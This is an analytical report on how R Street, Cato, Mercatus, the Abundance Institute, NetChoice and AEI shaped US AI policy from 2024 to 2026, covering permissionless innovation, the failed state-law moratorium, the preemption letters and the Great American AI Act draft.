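# The R Street Institute and its free-market allies on AI policy: Cato, Mercatus, the Abundance Institute, NetChoice and AEI

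## Who the groups are, what they share and how people move among them

The R Street Institute is a center-right think tank in Washington, D.C., that promotes free markets and what it calls limited, effective government. It opposes precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence, meaning rules that restrict a technology, or require permission to use it, before anyone has shown harm. The Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center, the Abundance Institute, NetChoice and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) usually take similar positions. Some of these groups signed joint letters on AI in 2024 and 2026. They draw on the same doctrine and often on the same few writers, but they are different kinds of organization, which determines who may speak for each group and what it can do besides publish.

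### Six organizations

R Street grew out of a dispute over climate change. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a free-market group, put up a billboard near Chicago that showed Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," with a caption about believing in global warming. Heartland canceled the campaign within a day. The staff of its Washington center on finance and insurance, who had learned of the billboard from a press release, resigned together and founded R Street under Eli Lehrer, promising not to promote climate skepticism. They continued their insurance work, including an annual report card on state insurance regulators, and later added criminal justice, energy, cybersecurity and technology. R Street also worked with the left from the start, publishing lists of wasteful federal subsidies with the environmental group Friends of the Earth.

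Cato is a libertarian think tank, also in Washington, which the industrialist Charles Koch helped found in the 1970s. Mercatus is a research center on the campus of George Mason University in Virginia. Richard Fink founded it at Rutgers University in 1980, and it moved to George Mason in the mid-1980s. It raises its own money, and its staff are independent of the university. It specializes in federal regulation. When the White House budget office asked the public in 2001 which rules to revise or scrap, Mercatus submitted 44 of the 71 proposals the office received. AEI is an older and broader conservative think tank. It takes no institutional positions, so its scholars speak only for themselves on AI.

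The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit devoted to emerging technologies, and it treats AI and energy supply as one subject. Unlike the other groups, NetChoice is a trade association. Its members are internet companies, including Google, Amazon and Meta, and it openly works on their behalf. Tax law limits how much a research charity such as Mercatus may lobby, while a trade association can make lobbying its main business. NetChoice also files lawsuits. Its challenges to Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation reached the Supreme Court, which sent both cases back to lower courts in 2024.

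### Permissionless innovation

The groups share the doctrine of permissionless innovation, developed chiefly by Adam Thierer at Mercatus. He now works at R Street. In a 2016 policy brief for Mercatus, Thierer and Michael Wilt defined it as a default that lets people experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm to society, and leaves the law to deal with any problems later. Hedger (2025) quoted the definition in full on behalf of NetChoice in *Comment for the Record*, and Mercatus Center's *Technology and Innovation* page still gives the default in nearly the same words.

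The argument starts from the premise that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose technology in advance, so a rule written early will probably aim at the wrong thing. Hedger calls for "regulatory humility" and argues that if all of today's car regulations had applied to the Ford Model T, the car industry as we know it would probably not exist.

The next argument is that rules can keep useful products from being built, and that this loss is harder to see than the harm from a bad product because people don't know what they missed. In an R Street Institute (2023) study of innovation culture, Thierer described an "innovation cage," in which archaic rules that benefit incumbent firms shut out newcomers by default. His main evidence is historical. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2024) told a House subcommittee that Congress and the Clinton administration had made freedom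 to innovate the default for the internet in the 1990s, that Europe had chosen mandates, and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are now American. The contrast is real, but it is weaker evidence than Thierer needs, because American firms also had deeper venture capital and a large home market with one language. A count of big companies cannot separate those advantages from the effect of light rules.

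Because the doctrine treats new rules as suspect, it relies on existing law to address harms. Thierer lists product recalls, the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights statutes and the common law courts, and he counts 436 federal departments that could use the powers they already have. He thinks Congress should legislate only where those tools leave a gap, and then one sector at a time, with separate bills for driverless cars and data privacy, for instance. He also thinks any such rule should address a system's outputs and not how its developers built it. This condition matters a good deal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because most proposals to oversee them concern training, testing and internal safeguards.

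The main objection is that some harms are irreversible or happen too fast for remedies that come afterwards. A lawsuit can compensate a person wrongly refused a loan, but it can do very little about an engineered disease or an attack that disables a power grid overnight. The definition allows precaution where the case for serious harm is "compelling." But for an unprecedented technology, most of the evidence about the worst outcomes consists of forecasts, which officials are supposed to discount under the doctrine.

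Thierer's reply in the 2024 statement is mostly about burden of proof. He wrote that too much of the debate concerns hypothetical worst cases out of science fiction, and that rules built on them treat developers as "guilty until proven innocent." For risks that nobody foresees, he relies on the courts and on voluntary standards, which experts can revise quickly. This is a fair answer to unfounded alarms, though much weaker against a harm that is unlikely but permanent. One remedy he names is a recall, which works for cars, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. R Street also wants government to leave these open models alone.

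Winter and Bullock, two critics of Thierer's doctrine, treat it in *Radical Optionality* as one possible answer to how to govern transformative AI. They concede that regulating the technology well will be unusually difficult, and they cite solar power, whose growth forecasters underestimated for more than a decade, as a cautionary example. Poor foresight is as good a reason to distrust early reassurance as it is to distrust early rules.

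### Shared staff, shared footnotes

Thierer's career is the clearest link between the groups. He was publishing through Mercatus in 2016 and as late as 2019. By March 2023 he was writing for R Street, and a year later he testified to Congress as a senior fellow there. He continued to argue for the doctrine at R Street, and Mercatus also kept it.

Dean W. Ball moved from Mercatus into government. He held posts at Mercatus, Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation when he set out a plan for overseeing the most capable models in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Within a couple of months he had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*. The office was then preparing the administration's AI Action Plan, on which several of these groups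 had just filed advice.

Joint work also links the groups. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote with Thierer for the Federalist Society, the conservative legal network, against "algorithmic fairness" rules in 2022 and against licensing AI in 2023. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at AEI, is an expert in the society's working group on emerging technology, according to PYMNTS's *Written By Will Rinehart*. Cato's main figures are Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow in technology policy, and Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow. They discussed the Action Plan together in a 2025 podcast episode, *From Risk to Innovation*.

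The footnotes show how small the circle is. R Street's filing on the Action Plan cites Ball, Mittelsteadt and Rinehart. The Abundance and NetChoice filings both cite Thierer. All three also draw on one venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. R Street and Abundance cite the same paper from the firm, and NetChoice quotes its co-founder Marc Andreessen. The three filings contain fewer independent lines of argument than the number of names in them suggests.

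### What each group asked for in March 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and in February the science office asked the public what it should include. Comments were due in March, and the government's collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 of them. Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an allied campaign group, singled out three in *What You Should Be Reading* (2025), which presented the filings from R Street, the Abundance Institute and NetChoice as the work of "three titans of technology policy." The three groups share a vocabulary and a fear of losing to China, but their requests differ more than that description suggests.

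R Street's comment, which Thierer signed, is the broadest. It wanted agencies to enforce existing law before writing new rules. Its top priority was a national framework for federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. This was meant to address the "patchwork," the groups' term for the differing state AI laws that a company must obey. The argument is that start-ups, unlike large firms, cannot afford the lawyers needed to comply. If Congress would not go that far, R Street suggested a "learning period moratorium," a fixed time during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. It cited as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and cities from singling out online commerce for tax, and a 2004 law that restrained federal regulators of private human spaceflight. This version of the moratorium would bind federal agencies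 as well as states and localities. The rest of the filing supported narrower export controls, an immigration policy that keeps bringing in skilled engineers, the treatment of AI training as fair use under copyright law, and electricity markets in which data centers can choose their supplier.

The Abundance Institute wanted the president to act at once on state AI laws. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February and proposed an "anti-patchwork" executive order. The order would have federal agencies explain which state AI rules could make a state ineligible for federal money, including semiconductor and broadband funds. States with friendlier rules would get faster federal permits, and federal contractors would be exempt from state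 AI laws that hindered their work. The attorney general would prepare to back private lawsuits against state laws under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with one another. The order would not have needed a vote in Congress, and it is a forceful use of federal power for groups that favor limited government to propose.

Chilson and Smith also proposed that Congress limit the liability of model developers for damage that third parties do with their models. They reason that a developer cannot foresee every use, that fear of lawsuits would lead developers to make their models too cautious, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most. Those who deploy a model for a particular purpose would stay liable. The proposal fits poorly with the doctrine of permissionless innovation, under which the public accepts less prevention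 because courts can provide a remedy later. The proposed law would shield one of the best-funded defendants from those lawsuits. Under Ball's framework, developers would receive protection from liability for customers' misuse of their models in exchange for opting in to certification by private bodies that government authorizes and oversees.

NetChoice's filing is a list of industry requests. Hedger asked the administration to settle the antitrust cases against large technology companies, undo Biden-era merger reporting rules, and replace an order on data centers that had wage and clean-energy conditions. He asked Congress for full tax write-offs for investment and a national privacy law that would override state ones. He based the privacy request on the familiar complaint about a patchwork of state laws, in this case privacy laws rather than AI laws. None of his six headline recommendations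 was the preemption of state AI laws, which R Street had put first.

Cato's contribution was a four-page comment by one scholar. In *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*, Mittelsteadt (2025) made two points, both against the administration. He warned against federal efforts to rid AI of ideological bias, arguing that no developer can remove bias completely and that compliance testing would slow the release of new models. He also criticized tariffs, noting that American factories meet about a fifth of the country's demand for power transformers, which every data center needs and which buyers already wait 120 to 210 weeks to receive. He said little about state laws, though by June he was writing for Cato about the safety risks of a regulatory patchwork.

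Mittelsteadt and Thierer both responded to Vice President Vance's address in Paris that February. Thierer quoted with approval its warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while Mittelsteadt objected to its promise to keep American AI free of ideological bias. They did not remain openly opposed. When the Action Plan appeared in July, Mittelsteadt's statement for the Cato Institute praised its emphasis on innovation, open-source models and cyber defense. AEI also held a panel that summer on the plan's goals and the obstacles to carrying it out, which AEI's *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes.

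### Mercatus in 2025 and 2026

Mercatus's work on AI goes beyond the slogans it shares with its allies, and a fair part of it is advice to the states. Ball (2025) wrote *State AI Policy Principles* for state policymakers who want the benefits of AI and a way to meet its challenges. The center also lists a paper on deepfakes that recommends that states hold bad actors liable for spreading malicious content and avoid unenforceable mandates. On this view, states may legislate on AI as long as their laws target conduct.

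Some of the work has little to do with the preemption fight. In *Request for Information—Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, Stratmann (2025), an economist at the center, asked federal agencies to treat tribal governments on a par with states in AI policy and to speed up their small pilot projects. Like Ball's paper for the states, his filing carries a notice that it does not represent an official position of Mercatus.

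The Mercatus Center set out its general line in its January 2026 newsletter, *What's Next for Mercatus in 2026* (2026). It promised to work for "post-hoc accountability over prior restraint" and against premature licensing and "model-based regulation," meaning rules that apply to a model itself rather than its use. Labor is a growing part of its agenda. The center has published on tax changes to help workers displaced by AI, and one of its scholars, in Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), favored letting employers reimburse AI training tax-free.

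### Money

R Street had revenue of $15.1 million in 2024 and a staff of about 90, according to tax filings. Mercatus had about three times as much revenue, $48.3 million in 2025. The public versions of these filings do not name donors, so outsiders have to infer who they are from other evidence. The Koch family has been a major supporter of Mercatus since the mid-1980s and gave more than $30 million to George Mason University, and Charles Koch is an emeritus member of the center's board. R Street's known ties are to insurers. By 2019 its board included people from State Farm and the reinsurer RenaissanceRe, two of the companies that had stopped funding Heartland, or said they would, in 2012.

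Critics say the groups' funding explains their policy positions. Rob Stein, a Democratic strategist, called Mercatus "ground zero" for deregulation in Washington. R Street faced a charge of hypocrisy in 2020, when it took a federally backed pandemic loan of between $1 million and $2 million. Lehrer answered that its position "has never been that the government had no role in the economy." Mercatus points out that it takes no money from the university or any government, and Mittelsteadt's filing for Cato states that it represents no party or special interest. These replies do not fully answer the critics. A notice that separates a scholar from an institution does not show how independent the institution is of its donors.

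The timing is some evidence that money did not create the think tanks' views. Thierer had published the doctrine by 2016, years before today's AI companies had chatbots, and the staff who left Heartland gave up a funded organization with no guarantee of money elsewhere. It is more likely that donors find people who already hold these views and pay for more of them to write, testify and file comments. That can tilt a public debate without changing what any of the writers believe. NetChoice's case is clearer because Google, Amazon and Meta pay it to represent them, and all three were among the companies whose antitrust troubles Hedger asked the administration to end.

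## The attempt to pause state AI laws, 2024 to 2025

R Street and 14 other signatories sent the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence a joint letter, which ALEC's *Letter to U.S. House AI Task Force* (2024) dates to May 6, 2024. ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, is a network of conservative state legislators that also signed, as did the campaign groups Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform. R Street is listed first. Cato, Mercatus, the Abundance Institute, NetChoice and AEI did not sign.

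The letter, the R Street Institute's *A Pro-Innovation Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out four principles. First, Congress should examine what existing law can do and change it only where it falls short. Second, it should draw on expertise the government already has, such as the voluntary AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead of creating an AI agency. Third, it should let people experiment. Fourth, it should avoid rules that would help China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates take the lead. The third principle includes the "Innovator's Presumption," under which the law treats an innovation as innocent until proven guilty. The signatories did not say what evidence would rebut the presumption or who would have to gather it, and a working rule would need to specify both.

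### R Street's learning period

The letter did not mention state laws. Thierer raised them that same spring, when he first proposed a "learning period" for AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* traces the idea to him. In April 2025, he presented a fuller version to a House working group. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) again made preemption his first choice and a moratorium his second, because he doubted that members could agree on what a federal framework should contain.

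Thierer's moratorium would again have covered new federal rules as well as state and local ones, for a period he did not specify. At a minimum, it would have kept states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, as California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have done. Thierer also wanted it to cover laws on algorithmic discrimination such as Colorado's, which requires companies to document their systems and assess them for bias if the systems help decide who gets a job or a home. Existing law would stay in force. He expected the moratorium to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to give officials time to learn which problems needed a rule.

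The precedents are the two from R Street's March filing, and both fit poorly with a pause that is meant to be temporary. Congress made the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 permanent in 2016, and the 2004 restraint on federal regulation of private spaceflight runs until 2028. Both are also much narrower than Thierer's proposal, since one concerned taxes and the other restricted a federal regulator in a very small industry.

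### The House and Senate versions

The provision that the House passed on May 22, 2025, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have restricted states more than R Street's proposal and did not bind federal agencies. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems," including laws already passed. In AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), Rinehart missed that the provision covered existing laws, writing that it "simply stops states from creating new, AI-only regulations for a while."

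The moratorium's exceptions were hard to interpret. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained that states could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable system. They admitted that the moratorium never defined "regulating." They advised states worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen their rules for all automated decision-making systems. But the moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems, so a court might well have found that it banned this workaround too.

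House Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority without facing a filibuster. But the Byrd rule bars provisions that are not mainly about the budget from such bills. The House had attached its ban to $500 million for modernizing government systems with AI, and Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* said that link was too weak to survive. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states that regulated AI would lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund. The Abundance Institute had suggested a similar use of broadband money in March, though by executive order. In MLex's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, Thierer said that the change probably made the moratorium "more palatable under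 the Byrd rule," and that reconciliation was the realistic route if not the preferable one.

Cruz then narrowed the condition. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under a revised version, states that regulated AI would be barred only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. But Venzke (2025), writing to senators on June 30 for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed the moratorium, still described the provision as a condition on broadband funding. By then Cruz had made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's leading Republican critic. The deal cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on subjects including child online safety and the use of a person's likeness, if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

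### Who backed it

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* names 41 supporters, including the Abundance Institute, AEI, Cato and NetChoice, as well as Google, Meta and the Meat Institute. It omits Mercatus and, more surprisingly, R Street, where the idea began. The list doesn't reliably show who was working together. AEI takes no institutional positions, and Rinehart was speaking for himself when he was quoted in the committee's accompanying release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The release also quoted Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform, both signatories of the 2024 letter, but not Cato or the Abundance Institute.

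The groups otherwise spoke separately. NetChoice's policy director, Hedger, applauded the House committee, and NetChoice later sent its own letter to the Senate. Thierer of R Street warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. Business associations did act jointly, in a letter to Senate leaders that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published on June 9. The think tanks shared an argument that originated with Thierer, whom Rinehart credited with the moratorium idea. Rinehart also quoted Chilson of the Abundance Institute on the absurdities of Colorado's law, which has to specify when a calculator counts as AI.

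Rinehart was also the most candid of the supporters. He gave the provision only qualified support because ten years seemed too long, and said he would be content with five. His best argument was that a moratorium would stop members of Congress from using activity in the states as an excuse to put off hard decisions. The history of preemption suggests that it would instead make Congress less likely to act. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears multiplying state rules more than a single federal one. Food manufacturers, for example, lobbied for national nutrition labels once many states had begun to consider their own. A moratorium would have removed AI companies' fear of state rules, and with it their main reason to accept a federal law.

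### How large was the patchwork?

Nearly every supporter cited a count of more than 1,000 AI bills in the first months of 2025. That figure is about right. Thierer reported 743 bills for all of 2024 and more than 900 by the end of March 2025. But a count of bills is a poor measure of what companies had to obey, because most bills die. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a New York University count of 107 AI laws that 41 states enacted in 2024. The two counts may use different definitions of an AI measure, but together they suggest that about one in seven of the 2024 bills became law.

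Most of those laws placed few duties on AI developers. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, 22 states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant requirements for developers. Supporters of the pause tended to blur these distinctions. NetChoice said the 1,000 bills were "to regulate American AI development," and Thierer called them "laws" in R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*.

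A better argument, which does not depend on the count, is that one strict law in California or New York can bind the whole country, because a developer will not build a separate model for each state. This objection differs from the complaint about a patchwork. If every company followed California's rules, there would be a single standard, but California would have written it. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, where the market is national. Conflicting state laws had not appeared in 2025, but they thought such laws could still arrive.

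Rinehart (2025) tried to estimate the cost of compliance in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, starting from California's official cost study of new rules under its consumer privacy act. One rule requires companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists assumed this would take each firm 120 hours in the first year at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the privacy act had to comply, the first year would cost $354 million. The economists also modeled cases in which only a quarter or half of the firms were covered and averaged the three results to get $207 million, but Rinehart preferred the estimate that included every firm.

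The arithmetic is correct up to this point. Rinehart then estimated that full compliance would cost $8 billion to $12 billion over ten years, discounted at 2 percent a year, but his own inputs give a much lower total. He assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 percent of the first, which comes to at most about $1.3 billion before discounting. Even if every firm paid the full first-year cost in each of the ten years, the total would be $3.5 billion. His ten-year figures for the companion rule on automated decisions are too high by a similar factor.

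He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. For the risk assessment, Claude's and Grok's estimates were 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 included the official figure. Rinehart took the results as a sign that governments underestimate costs, though he called all such estimates "heroic." In September he used four models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, put the cost for most firms at $2 million to $6 million over a decade, within a full range of $620,000 to $8.3 million. He conceded that his economy-wide totals were sure to exceed the real impact. The calculations relied on chatbots' guesses and included no firm's actual spending.

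The larger problem is that the estimates measure the cost of one state's rules, while the patchwork argument is about the extra cost of complying with several differing sets of rules. A federal law with the same duties could cost firms as much. Frazier and Thierer also expected most of California's privacy act to survive the moratorium, so the pause might not have saved firms much of the $354 million.

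### Opposition and defeat

The opponents included many politicians a limited-government group would want as allies. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the Senate against the provision. Venzke quotes their request to "let states function as the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be." A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators, whose letter appears in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, argued that states should not wait for Congress to act on AI, given its long failure to act on privacy and social media. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* also lists 40 state attorneys general and a number of evangelical organizations among the opponents. The Heritage Foundation, a larger conservative think tank than R Street, warned of damage to the constitutional role of state legislatures in a statement included in the Senate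 Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

The Blackburn deal lasted about a day. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* attributes its collapse to a letter from 130 organizations, which argued that the "undue or disproportionate burden" wording could still doom state laws on children's safety. Cruz would not remove the words, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. Thierer had considered and dismissed the same objection on June 30. He expected instead that states would stretch the exemption for general laws to regulate AI under another name. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

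With a margin that wide, some of the moratorium's backers must have voted to remove it, so the vote is not a reliable measure of opinion on preemption. Even the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, denied that almost all senators were against a ban on state AI laws. It attributed the defeat to how the drafters had shaped the provision to fit reconciliation.

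Thierer said more about the consequences than the causes. He came closest to a diagnosis before the vote, when he warned that detailed exemptions invite every interest group to ask for another until the effort fails. In the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), he had also argued that narrow measures stood the best chance, because on privacy Congress had tried to settle too much at once and passed nothing. That argument counts against the provision he supported, which would have suspended most AI-specific state laws for a decade.

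### The federalism objection

Groups that favor limited government usually want decisions made close to the people they affect, but several of them were asking the federal government to stop 50 state legislatures from regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace state laws. A Lawfare article argued that the ban would conflict with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not delegated to the federal government. Fu and Phillips-Robins note more specifically that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private actors there.

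Thierer gave his fullest reply in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025. Thierer (2025) argued in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that the Constitution gives Congress the lead in protecting interstate commerce so that it can remove barriers states put up against one another. He said that a state that regulates models sold nationwide is governing people who never elected its legislature, and that the "laboratories" ideal breaks down when one or two large states set the rule for everyone, because no other state can then try something lighter. He added that state officials lack the technical staff and classified intelligence needed to judge the security risks of frontier models.

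This is a good answer for frontier models but a weaker one for everything else the House provision covered. A Colorado rule on how Denver landlords screen tenants with software is mostly a matter for Colorado, even if the software comes from California. The historical examples Frazier and Thierer offered in June have a similar limit. When Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978, a federal aviation agency had already existed for 20 years. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a closer match because it didn't replace the taxes it blocked with a new federal one, but it left the rest of state law alone.

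By September Thierer still allowed for another moratorium, but he had also set out a more limited form of preemption. Congress would override state rules on frontier models and leave oversight of their safety and security to NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more money and authority if needed. Congress would also block state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments during development. States could still punish harmful uses under general laws and decide how their own police, schools and election offices use AI. Thierer was also open to new "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. This partly answers the complaint that the moratorium offered nothing in return for suspending state laws.

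## The 2026 campaign for a federal law overriding state rules

In December 2025, five months after the Senate voted down the moratorium, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's truthful outputs. NetChoice later filed comments supporting that instruction. The order left states free to enforce their general laws and set out the need for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, which only Congress could enact.

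### Two letters to Congress

On January 28, 2026, representatives of 43 organizations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited time. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists all the signatories, starting with the group's head of government affairs, Brent Gardner. Thierer signed on behalf of R Street, Chilson on behalf of the Abundance Institute and Amy Bos on behalf of NetChoice. R Street also posted the letter, as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026).

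The signatories repeated the argument about start-ups and the patchwork of state laws, and added that companies pass compliance costs on to consumers. Existing laws would stay in force while Congress worked out a lasting framework. The request resembles R Street's learning period, but it would bind only the states. The signatories did not specify which state laws should be overridden or for how long.

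The White House published its own proposal on March 20, a four-page National Policy Framework with requests to Congress in seven areas. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," but to leave states free to protect children, prevent fraud and decide where data centers go. In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues called it the administration's clearest statement of what it wanted from Congress, but said it was short on details and left possible tradeoffs unresolved. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) replied to such criticism by comparing the framework to a term sheet, the outline that parties to a deal exchange before drafting a contract.

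Chilson also denied that the framework would give AI companies immunity, arguing that it would preserve general tort law and block only new state rules that make developers liable for harm third parties cause. His March 2025 filing with Smith had asked Congress for more protection than that.

A second letter followed on March 24, published by Independent Women (2026), a conservative women's group. Gardner again signed first. The letter has 32 signatures from 31 organizations, including two from Advancing American Freedom. The signatories praised Trump's leadership at length and urged Congress to adopt his whole framework, whereas the January letter had asked for a temporary measure and left the details open.

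| Group | January 28: temporary preemption | March 24: the President's framework |
|---|---|---|
| R Street | Signed (Thierer) | Did not sign |
| Abundance Institute | Signed (Chilson) | Signed (Chilson) |
| NetChoice | Signed (Bos) | Signed (Bos) |
| Cato | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Mercatus | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| AEI | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### What a missing signature can show

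R Street's absence from the March letter is weak evidence of a break with the White House, because 15 of the 43 organizations that signed in January did not sign the second letter. They include the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank that often sides with R Street, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies that had no obvious reason to turn against preemption. Timing may explain some of the missing signatures. The March letter describes the framework as delivered "today," although the White House had released it four days earlier, which suggests that the organizers wrote quickly and gave groups little time to get approval.

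One possible substantive reason for R Street's absence is that the framework asked Congress to require "age-assurance," meaning checks on a user's age. R Street had repeatedly warned against laws that mandate age verification. This is an inference from its other work, as the letters give no reasons for anyone's absence.

AEI takes no institutional positions, so its absence is not evidence of what its scholars think. Mercatus's absence is harder to interpret, though it is consistent with its scholars' habit of filing comments in their own names. Tax limits on lobbying are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since R Street is also a charity and signed in January.

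There is better evidence about Cato, because one of its scholars reviewed the framework when it came out. He approved of its central idea, that the federal government should lead on how companies develop models while states keep their ordinary powers over fraud and consumer protection. He also welcomed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. But he doubted that age checks can protect privacy, and he thought it was a mistake to leave the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, because start-ups would struggle to get data in the meantime. He saw "apparent hypocrisy" in the administration's request for a law against government pressure on AI companies while it was in a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Signing the March letter would have meant dropping all these reservations. Cato plainly favored preemption,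 so its absence from the letter is not a sign of opposition.

### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

Neither letter offered opponents of preemption anything in return. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that the campaign would need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Jung works at TechFreedom, a technology think tank outside the six groups.

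Two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write such a deal. On June 4, days after Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, and Obernolte's office invited comments before formal introduction (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

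The bipartisan draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their general laws and their laws on how companies sell or use AI after its release, so the draft is much narrower than the House moratorium of 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives a list from Trahan's office of the state laws that would be preempted, including a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized."

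In return, developers would accept federal duties, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The duties would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computational operations. These companies would have to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and risk assessments. They would also have to tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

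Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a framework explaining how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, these developers would have to hire a licensed private auditor. The auditor would see unredacted records and judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

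The preemption and the transparency reports are close to what Thierer proposed in September 2025. Regular audits conflict with permissionless innovation because they examine how a company builds and guards its models before any harm has occurred.

Hedger, responding for NetChoice, still called the draft "a great start" and praised the single federal standard, the planned study of government censorship and the decision to punish people who abuse AI tools instead of the companies that make them. He wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that he thought could expose trade secrets. In a mostly descriptive primer, the Cato Institute presented the draft as the first comprehensive federal AI bill and left the consequences for free expression to later work.

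The audits may be weaker than Hedger feared. Bullock, quoted earlier criticizing Thierer's doctrine, points out that the federal center could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to records. But the draft does not clearly require a company to improve safeguards that an auditor finds inadequate. Bullock still considered the federal half of the bill the best framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety.

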